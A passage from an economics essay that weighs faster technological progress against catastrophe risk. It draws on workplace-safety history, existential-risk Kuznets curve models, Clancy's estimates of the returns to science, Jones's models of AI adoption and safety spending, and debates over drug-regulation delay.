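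| Record | Early rate | Later rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining deaths per 100,000 workers | About 300 (1900) | About 9 (a century later) | 97% |
| Iron and steel deaths per 100,000 workers | 220 (1907) | 26.3 (2019) | 88% |
| Coal-mining injuries per million hours | 89.9 (1931) | 42.6 (1970) | 53% |
| Manufacturing injuries per million hours | 24.2 (1926) | 15.2 (1970) | 37% |

Americans got much richer over this period, but wealth didn't make work safer at first. Between the early 1890s and the early 1900s, the yearly death rate in American soft-coal mines rose from 2.52 to 3.53 per thousand workers. In Britain, where wages were lower, the rate in mines fell from 1.61 to 1.28. American mine owners had cheap coal and expensive labour, so they chose methods that produced more coal per worker but killed more workers. In factories, Aldrich estimates that each extra horsepower per worker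 went with an injury rate up to 3% higher from 1869 to 1927.

Workers also did not demand safety as their wages rose. The Roots of Progress cites records of more than 50,000 strikes in the building and coal trades during the last two decades of the 19th century. Only eleven were directly about safety, and coal miners struck at least six times against safety measures.

Technology and regulation together reduced some of the dangers of railroad work. Trainmen used to go between moving freight cars to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes. Automatic couplers and better air brakes removed much of this danger and raised productivity, so companies began installing them after 1888, and Congress made them compulsory in 1893. Between 1895 and 1901, yearly deaths from coupling fell from 1.20 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen, and deaths from braking fell from 2.44 to 2.03. But the total death rate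 rose from 6.45 to 7.35 because other dangers grew.

The lasting decline began when the law made accidents expensive. Around 1900, the families of about half the workers killed on the job received nothing, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. A federal law of 1908 raised the cost of a railroad worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Over the next decade or so, most states replaced liability for negligence with workers' compensation. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006) places this change at the centre of Progressive Era reform. Employers now had to pay for injuries regardless of fault, so they hired safety engineers, put guards on machines and trained their workers. In the steel industry, deaths per hour worked fell by two thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39.

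Aldrich finds that the new laws had little effect on small firms, which paid nearly the same insurance premium whatever their accident record. These firms could buy the same machines as large firms and operated in the same increasingly rich country, so their experience shows how much the incentive mattered.

Wealth and general technology also made work safer. Electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that used to catch workers' clothes, and many people moved from farms and mines into shops and offices. Aldrich estimates that safety technology and practices, not counting lower staff turnover and shorter hours, cut injury rates by about half between 1926 and 1945. But fast growth could make work more dangerous for a while. Manufacturing injuries rose by about a quarter in the boom of the 1960s, and the resulting political pressure led Congress to create a federal safety regulator.

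So progress supplied the means of making work safer, but firms used them much more when they had to pay for the harm. This supports Crawford's view that safety is achievable but has to be pursued deliberately, more than it supports the idea that growth alone will produce it.

### Why safety is a luxury

Economists have argued that richer societies should put more effort into safety. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but an extra year of life is worth more to someone with two cars than to someone with none. According to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, Robert Hall and Chad Jones showed in 2007 that, under many conventional assumptions, people should put a growing share of their resources into living longer as they get richer. In 2016, Jones extended the idea to show that, to be safer, a society might choose slower growth in consumption than it could achieve.

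The utility function from the discussion of compounding growth makes this precise. Let C be consumption, measured so that C = 1 is the level at which life is only just worth living. The value of an extra year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is then

u(C) / (u′(C)·C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1), or ln C when γ = 1.

| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
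| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 36 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 10 | 35 |

With γ = 1.5, someone who consumes 9 would pay up to 0.4% of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a year of life. Someone who consumes four times as much would pay up to 1%. This makes safety what economists call a luxury good, meaning people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. With γ = 0.5, the share hardly rises and stays below 0.2%.

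### Aschenbrenner's first model and Thorstad's criticism

Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to the survival of humanity in the 2019 draft, and a revised version appeared as a working paper in 2020. Its economy has one sector that produces consumption goods, C, and another that produces safety goods, H, which include pollution controls and secure laboratories. The hazard rate is

h = h₀ · C^ε · H^(−β),

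where h₀ is a constant, and ε (epsilon) and β (beta) measure how strongly consumption raises the danger and safety goods reduce it. If both sectors double in size, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(ε−β).

When ε is smaller than β, a society that devotes a fixed share of its workers and scientists to safety becomes safer as it grows. When ε is somewhat larger, a fixed share ends in disaster, but if the society keeps moving people into safety work as it gets richer, the hazard rate can rise and then fall. Aschenbrenner thought this might describe our time of perils, in which we can already destroy ourselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. If ε is much larger and new ideas quickly become harder to find, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

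This rise and fall of existential risk is called an *existential-risk Kuznets curve*, by analogy with the "environmental Kuznets curve", in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. The curve doesn't require people to care about the distant future, because growing wealth makes even impatient people want to protect their own lives.

Thorstad's first objection, as Harris explains, is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear for humanity's survival worry mainly about technologies such as synthetic biology and AI. A terrorist with an engineered virus is dangerous however much everyone else consumes. Thorstad also doubts that moving workers into safety work is always enough. With present technology, no number of extra workers could deflect a very large asteroid. Developing the technology to do so might make matters worse, because people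 could also use it to steer asteroids towards the Earth. Finally, real societies may not spend what an ideal planner would on safety.

### The newer model

In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make technology the source of danger. An imaginary planner for the whole world decides what fraction x of potential output people may consume, and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. If A is the level of technology, consumption is A·x and the hazard rate is

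h = h₀ · A^α · x^β.

Better technology raises the hazard rate if x stays the same, while sacrificing consumption lowers it. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2, as in their simulation, and technology doubles in a society that has so far consumed everything it could.

| Choice after technology doubles | Consumption | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consume everything (x = 1) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Give up 29% (x = 0.71) | 1.4 times | Unchanged |
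| Give up half (x = 0.5) | Unchanged | Half |

If β exceeds α, progress lets people become both richer and safer. Otherwise, they cannot lower the hazard rate without consuming less than before, and only ending all consumption could prevent catastrophe.

The planner should keep making sacrifices until the benefit of consuming slightly more equals the cost of the added danger. With V as the discounted value of humanity's future, that means

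C^(1−γ) = β · h · V.

The left side is the wellbeing people gain from a small percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss. While people are poor, the left side is larger even at x = 1, so the planner gives up no output and the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually the two sides become equal. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of output, and the hazard rate equals C^(1−γ)/(β·V).

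This last expression shows why long-run survival depends on γ. If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while V approaches a ceiling, so the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level. Catastrophe is therefore eventually certain whenever γ is 1 or less, even with an ideal planner.

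The new model seems to meet Thorstad's first objection, but it assumes that people can always contain a dangerous technology by giving up enough of its benefits. Replacing x with C/A gives h = h₀ · A^(α−β) · C^β. Since β is larger than α, the hazard rate still rises with consumption, and it falls with technology if consumption stays the same. The assumption is plausible for nuclear power or industrial chemicals, but much less plausible for the knowledge of how to make a virus, which a few people could misuse even if everyone else had given up the benefits.

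### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%. They choose the remaining values so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, as in the Stern Review, and peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, but it would be zero if people never made any sacrifice for safety.

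They then suppose that technology leaps forward by ten years today, which makes the world 22% richer at once, and that growth continues normally afterwards. Civilization skips a decade at a hazard rate that would have started at 0.1% and grown by 2% a year. Cumulative risk falls by

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011,

which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain from such a large advance. Reducing the hazard rate by 2.6% in every future year, without any extra growth, would do as much good. The gain comes entirely from spending less time at dangerous levels of technology. In the simulation, people would have made no sacrifices for safety during the skipped decade, and afterwards they follow the same policy at each level of technology as they would have without the leap. The effect of wealth on safety accounts for the 65%, because without it nobody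 would survive to benefit from the leap.

A permanent acceleration would achieve much more. If growth doubled to 4% a year, cumulative risk would fall by at least half, and the chance of survival would rise to at least 81%. Expecting a richer future would also give people more reason to protect it, even before the extra growth arrived.

These figures depend on the assumptions. The benefit of a ten-year leap is roughly proportional to today's hazard rate, and it disappears if γ is 1 or less. Macroeconomic studies often put γ between 1 and 2, but they estimate how people respond to changes in wages and interest rates, which is little evidence of what people would give up to prevent extinction. The 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the graph clear.

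Growth also reduces risk slowly in the simulation. Once the hazard rate settles into its long-run decline, it falls by only 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve. Replying to leopold's 2019 post on the first draft, the commenter Alex HT pointed out that the long-term benefits of faster growth may never materialize if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years. Meanwhile, growth in consumption slows from 2% a year to 0.8%, because people put so much of their extra output into safety. Progress advocates who welcome the result are therefore relying on people to give up more than half of the growth in consumption that technology makes possible.

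Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing forward "the day when regulation is severe", so the model does not support light regulation. They distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen's opposition to heavy regulation of AI. They also find that making people richer affects safety policy in much the same way as making them more patient. A risk researcher who persuades governments to care more about the future could therefore achieve some of what faster growth would.

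A high γ, which makes long-run survival possible in one model, also weakens the case for accepting danger in return for growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the decision whether to adopt transformative AI. Its planner tolerates very little existential risk when γ is above 1, however much AI would speed up growth.

Sacrifices for safety can also change how speed affects transition risk. Once people make the best possible sacrifices, the threshold above which ζ makes speed dangerous rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), partly because some precautions protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, costs the same whether ten laboratories or a hundred are doing risky research. But every laboratory needs its own safety cabinets, so for such precautions the model exaggerates the advantage of speed. In the simulation, the sacrifices don't begin for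 another 25 years, so for now the threshold is still 1.

### Nobody buys safety for the whole world

Shulman's objection that no planner makes these choices for all of humanity also applies to the newer model. Protection from extinction is a *public good*, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it.

The simulation gives a rough estimate of this effect. If whoever sets safety policy counts only a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do, and every other assumption stays the same, sacrifices begin about a century from now instead of in 25 years. The hazard rate peaks at nearly 0.9%, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to about 10%. The public-good problem doesn't eliminate the Kuznets curve, since the hazard rate still falls eventually, but it makes the peak far more dangerous.

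Trammell argued in reply to Shulman that governments do more damage by neglecting future generations than by neglecting people in other countries. He suggested that the United States might pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared equally about everyone now alive, and many orders of magnitude more if it stopped discounting the welfare of its own future citizens.

Shulman thought the opposite. Patience raises the value of safety, but it also raises the stakes in a conflict over who will control the future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists who feared permanent totalitarianism argued for attacking first. Shulman believed that the danger to people alive today alone justifies plenty of spending on safety, and that cooperation between countries would secure most of the benefits.

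Accident law supports Shulman here. American employers started to take safety seriously when legislatures made them pay for the harm they caused, but no legislature can make rival states pay for the harm they cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They cite a 2024 paper in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary standards that give the distant future little weight.

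### Disasters that allow no second try

People made factories safer largely by learning from accidents. The Roots of Progress begins with Angelo Guira, a teenage steelworker who died when a red-hot pipe went through his body. The mill put up a guard plate afterwards. In 1940, six mine explosions killed 276 men, and federal inspections began the following year. People could not learn from human extinction in this way because no one would survive it.

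Liability fails for a similar reason. Workers' compensation made companies careful because they expected to have to pay it, and insurers could set premiums because accidents were common enough to estimate their frequency. A company whose product might kill everyone can lose no more than it owns, and nobody would be left to claim damages after an extinction.

Crawford concedes much of this. He says that most past improvements in safety were reactive, and that people will have to anticipate more dangers as technology becomes more powerful. But he thinks prediction has limits, beyond which it becomes what Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper call "prophecy", an attempt to know what nobody can yet know. For example, nobody guessed at first that X-rays were harmful. He puts some of his hope in general capabilities that protect against whole classes of danger. Drugs that worked against many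 kinds of virus, for instance, would help in a pandemic nobody had foreseen.

Some catastrophes might also be preceded by smaller versions that serve as warnings, such as a limited outbreak of an engineered disease. People could then learn from a disaster they had survived, as they did in the mines. But they may not act on the warning. Crawford lists a new pandemic among the dangers that governments still neglect, even after COVID-19.

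## Estimates that set benefits against catastrophe risk

The biology that helps people make vaccines may also help someone design a virus. Whether faster progress is worth such dangers depends on how large they are compared with the benefits. Two economists have tried to measure both in the same units.

### A year without science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy asks what would happen if the world stopped doing science for a year. People would be slightly poorer and less healthy than otherwise, but they would gain a year before small groups, or even individuals, could engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy wrote the study at Open Philanthropy, where the answer bears on whether to fund projects that make scientific institutions more effective.

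He begins with a parent who cares about a child, born just as this dangerous period starts, and a future grandchild. A year of science now means one more year of danger. If the child dies in that year, the grandchild is never born, so an added chance d of dying puts two lives at risk. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild enjoys them. If each life is worth U, and science improves the grandchild's life by a fraction x through higher income and y through better health, science is worthwhile when

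2dU < (x + y)U, or d < (x + y)/2.

Clancy assumes that technology raises incomes by 1% a year and that a year without science would cut that growth by a quarter, partly because about a quarter of patents cite scientific papers. A year of science therefore makes everyone 0.25% richer from then on. On his scale, a healthy year at today's income is worth 2, and a 0.25% rise in income adds 0.0025, so x is about 0.125%. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about four months a year. Clancy credits science with 56% of that rise, which makes y about 0.26%. The break-even value of d is then about 0.2%, so science is worthwhile unless the new danger kills more than about one person in 500 in an average year. By comparison, COVID-19 killed roughly one person in 800 in 2021.

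The full model covers the world's population and adds realistic delays. Discoveries take about 20 years to become useful technologies in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide, whereas a virus can cross the world in weeks. In the model, a year of science adds a year of danger about 15 years from now, and its benefits arrive about 74 years from now. Clancy also discounts later effects by 2% a year because he expects some upheaval, most likely transformative AI, to make past trends useless as a guide, not because he thinks future people matter less.

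### Two groups of forecasters

Clancy bases his estimates of the danger on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people forecast catastrophes and argued about them. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were experts. For engineered pandemics, he uses the forecasts of up to 89 superforecasters and just 14 biosecurity experts. The two groups still disagreed widely after hearing each other's arguments. The first row of the table gives their median forecasts, and the other two give the yearly risks that Clancy infers from their answers.

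| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pandemic kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Added chance of dying, per year of the dangerous period | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction, per year of the dangerous period | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

If pandemics kill people but civilization always recovers, the benefits of science outweigh the risks under both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. Clancy compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With no dangerous period, the dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good. This falls to 68 times with the superforecasters' figures and 48 times with the experts'. The added chance of dying would have to reach 0.13% a year to cancel the benefits, more than three times what the experts' answers imply.

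These results come from a version of the model in which health gains gradually slow down. In a simpler version, science permanently raises population growth, and the returns are 331, 326 and 239. Clancy thinks the truth is between the two versions.

### When civilization might not recover

Extinction would also destroy everything that might have come afterwards. Clancy measures this loss in years of the present world, with today's population living as well as it does now. In the version with slowing health gains, his results imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. Dividing that by the extra chance of extinction shows how valuable the future must be before science becomes a bad bargain:

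- Superforecasters: 0.03 / 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000 years
- Biosecurity experts: 0.0215 / 0.00023 ≈ 95 years

The gain is slightly smaller in the second line because more people die before they can benefit. The two figures rise to about 91,000 and 472 years in the simpler version of the model.

Someone who shares Cowen's guess that civilization has another 700 or 800 years should therefore favour faster science on the superforecasters' figures but oppose it on the experts'. Someone who expects a million good years should oppose it on both sets of figures. Discounting future wellbeing can reverse the answer again. If incomes keep growing by 1% a year, a discount rate of 1.4% makes the future worth about 95 years of the present. The British Treasury discounted health at 1.5%, which is therefore very close to the dividing line on the experts' figures.

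Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. The tournament asked people to predict one another's answers, and those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Participants who worried most about AI also seemed more pessimistic in general. They gave natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes a 0.14% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, against 0.01% among those who worried least about AI. Clancy also cites an older exercise in which experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but there seems to have been one.

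This is modest evidence, because predicting other people's opinions is different from predicting pandemics. Also, even if the true average were 2.75 attacks a decade, about a quarter of decades would have one or none.

Favoring the superforecasters does not settle the matter either. Clancy gives the experts a 25% chance of being right, and even if they are, he sees a 50% chance that the danger no longer depends on new discoveries in biology. Averaged over these possibilities, a year of science adds about 0.003% to the chance of extinction, nearly all of it from the experts' forecast. Science then does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 1,000 years of the present, compared with 19,000 years on the superforecasters' figures alone.

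### What ends the danger

The weakest assumption in Clancy's main calculation is that the dangerous period ends only with an upheaval such as transformative AI, whose timing doesn't depend on the pace of science. Under this assumption, faster science brings forward the start of the danger but not the end, so it always adds exposure. In their simplest model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the opposite, that people reach safety sooner if technology advances faster, which is largely why they are more favourable to speed.

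Clancy takes their argument seriously. Research on AIDS and COVID-19 grew quickly after those diseases appeared, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 dealt with COVID-19. Both groups of forecasters also expect the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, even without transformative AI. If a year of science brought forward both the start and the end of the danger, it would not increase total exposure to that danger, and a lasting acceleration would reduce total exposure.

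Better science might instead make each dangerous year safer. At a 2% yearly chance of upheaval, the danger lasts 50 years on average, so one extra year lengthens it by 2%. To compensate, a programme that brought science forward by a year would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2%. Clancy's rough guess is that a year of science would cut that risk by 0.26%.

Higher forecasts of biological risk would lower Clancy's break-even figures in proportion. If the extinction estimate doubles, the future needs to be worth only half as much for a pause to make sense. But this applies only to danger that depends on new science. If AI lets people misuse what biologists have already published, a pause in science would not prevent the danger, however severe. In that case, Clancy finds that the returns to science are positive at almost any level of risk.

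The estimates also depend on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Clancy put the yearly chance at 1.6%. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in April 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was arrival by 2032. That forecast implies a yearly chance of about 11%, if the chance is constant.

| Yearly chance of upheaval | Past trends still hold when the danger starts (year 15) | Past trends still hold when the benefits arrive (year 74) |
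|---|---|---|
| 2% (Clancy) | 74% | 22% |
| 11% | 18% | 0.02% |

If transformative AI arrives soon, ordinary science poses less danger but has almost no benefit, because its benefits come much later than its dangers. A progress advocate who expects transformative AI within a decade therefore can't rely on Clancy's estimate of the returns to science, and has to argue for faster AI development.

### Growth at the price of a yearly risk

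In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Chad Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year people use it, and asks how long they should keep using it.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings is worth more than the lives it puts at risk:

h · v(c) ≤ g

Here h is the hazard rate, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. US estimates are about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for yearly consumption per person, so v is about 6 today. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, people should continue until v reaches 10.

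How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. When γ = 1, v = 6 + ln c, so v reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. When γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes four and a half years at the same growth rate.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Cumulative risk | Chance of extinction |
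|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 0.40 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 0.045 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 0.024 | 2% |

If the hazard rate is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at once in all three cases, because v is already above g/h = 5. Jones says he made up both hazard rates, but with γ = 1, choosing the higher one changes the result from 40 years of AI to none.

The model also assumes that growth happens only while people use AI. Once they stop, their consumption stays at the same level forever, so stopping looks worse than it would if ordinary growth could resume.

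### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt AI. It also includes the possibility that AI extends people's lives. The case of γ = 2 is easy to work out by hand.

Yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, so it can never exceed 7, and someone at today's level of consumption already has 6. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and sets the yearly chance of dying at 1%, so together they reduce the value of future years by 2% a year. The 1/c term also shrinks at the rate of growth. Over all future years, total wellbeing is

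- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- With AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Now suppose that AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

- With AI and longer lives: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458

The acceptable risk rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Faster growth can at most close the small gap between 6 and 7, but longer life gives people more years at a level close to 7. Bostrom's later model of when to develop superintelligent AI also depends heavily on life expectancy.

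| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies much less risk than doubling life expectancy does.

One might expect people who care more about the future to accept less risk. They do if AI brings only wealth. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations live longer too. (The rate can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate from it, to count the growing number of people.)

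I don't think a risk researcher needs to accept that 91%.

Jones's estimate in *The AI Dilemma* depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever, assuming the death rate would otherwise never improve. If ordinary medicine could achieve the same gains a century later, or if waiting could make AI safer, a patient society would have good reason to wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the paper explicitly considers pauses and, after a correction in August 2025, finds that a pause is sometimes best.

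Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he notes that accepting that view would lower the acceptable risk.

### A much stricter limit

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They suppose that AI takes over the economy's main decisions and raises growth to 30% a year. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. That is below the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI, one of the lowest estimates in the paper.

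Much of this caution comes from how well off they assume people already are. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is just worth living. With γ = 1.5, people then already have 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, and AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's models. Putting Jones's figure into the same formula gives very different limits:

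| γ | Acceptable risk in the paper | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 times consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

If the highest acceptable risk is 16%, someone who trusts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% should go ahead, but someone who trusts the 20% estimate that the paper lists for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio should not.

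Growiec and Prettner's other main conclusion, that even unlikely catastrophes justify heavy spending on safety, holds up better. With γ = 1, they find that society should give up as much as 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, at 30% growth, consumption multiplies by eight in seven years, so society would be consuming at the level of seven years earlier. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still 80%.

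### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts with COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their own economic activity. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

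In his main case, AI carries a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result counts only the lives of people already alive, and counting one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

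The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about how well safety spending works, which nobody knows. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations, but zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the risk in his main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level would be zero.

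Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Spending has grown since then, but the gap was so large that rough estimates are enough to support Jones's conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't depend on valuing distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that this is an advantage, because democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

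The case for slowing down is more sensitive to such values. Clancy's answer depends on whether the future is worth centuries or many thousands of years. Greater concern for the future can raise or lower Jones's acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Both answers also depend on a probability that informed people estimate very differently.

### Evidence that could narrow the range

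Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not help much in deciding which group is right. The superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill over 1% of humanity by 2030, and the biosecurity experts gave 1.22%. If no such pandemic happens by then, the odds that the superforecasters are right should rise by only about 1%.

Researchers could learn more from smaller, more frequent events, for example by comparing forecasts of attempted biological attacks with the number that occur. They could also use harmless organisms to test whether people without specialist training can complete difficult laboratory steps using published papers and AI. If so, a lack of new discoveries is probably not the main obstacle to an attack, and slowing basic science would prevent less of the danger than Clancy's main calculation assumes.

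For AI, the most useful measurement would be how much additional safety research reduces dangerous behaviour in new models, including behaviour the researchers did not train against. This would help replace Jones's guess about how effective spending is. Records of how much AI shortens the development of successful medicines would test his assumption about longer lives. Economists could also ask people directly what risk of extinction they would accept for more wealth or a longer life.

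## Whether caution costs lives

Progress advocates often argue for speed by counting the deaths that delay causes. If a new medicine will save 12,000 lives a year, each month of delay leads to a thousand deaths, however good the reason for it. Critics of drug regulators made this argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Victims nobody can name

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, they or their families can sue, and politicians want to know who was to blame. When officials hold back a good drug, some patients die of their disease whom the drug would have saved, but nobody can tell which ones, so hardly anyone complains. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be more cautious than patients would want.

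Tristan Harris discusses the AI version of this argument in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and it killed Harris's mother in 2018. If AI could cure it, the argument goes, anyone who slowed AI down would in effect be letting people die. Harris says accelerationists call these unseen deaths the "invisible graveyard", and he asks whether AI can deliver the cure.

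The difference in visibility explains why regulators might be too slow, but showing that they are too slow requires evidence about both kinds of mistake.

### What delay has cost in medicine

American drug law became much stricter after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

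The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 drug law. He concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But the law probably didn't cause the whole fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and threefold in Britain. And not every missing drug was a loss. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products that it had allowed onto the market before 1962, it judged about three in ten ineffective.

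In the *Cato Journal* in 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that America's stricter drug rules saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives a decade compared with other countries' rules, and that 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade were lost to delay. The second range is wide because it depends on guesses about drugs that might have arrived sooner.

Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which greatly shortened reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the law was responsible for all the harm done by drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, they estimated the loss at no more than 56,000 years. This is strong evidence for reviewing trial results faster, but it is little evidence for or against skipping trials, because companies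 still had to run the same ones. However, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Jason Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later.

The right amount of caution depends on the disease. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk regulators should accept of approving a useless drug if they wanted to do the most good for patients. The usual limit is 2.5%. The best limit they found was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but below 2.5% for some milder conditions.

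Using the average number of lives saved per day can also exaggerate how many deaths caution causes. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or about 39,000 a day. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, eleven months before American regulators authorized it. But factories could not have made billions of doses at once, so finishing the trials a day earlier would have saved far fewer than 39,000 people.

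Andreessen extended the argument to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The drug studies show that needless delay kills people, but not that any delay does. Philipson and colleagues could compare benefits with harms because a bad drug injures a limited number of people before companies withdraw it, but no one could withdraw an AI system that had already killed everyone. By Andreessen's reasoning, it would also be murder to release a deadly system that a few more months of work would have made safe.

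### An operation for a fatal disease

Bostrom, who had put safety far ahead of speed in *Astronomical Waste*, makes a more careful version of this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks what would be best for people who are already alive. Bostrom thinks building superintelligent AI is more like risky surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers use. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes dramatically.

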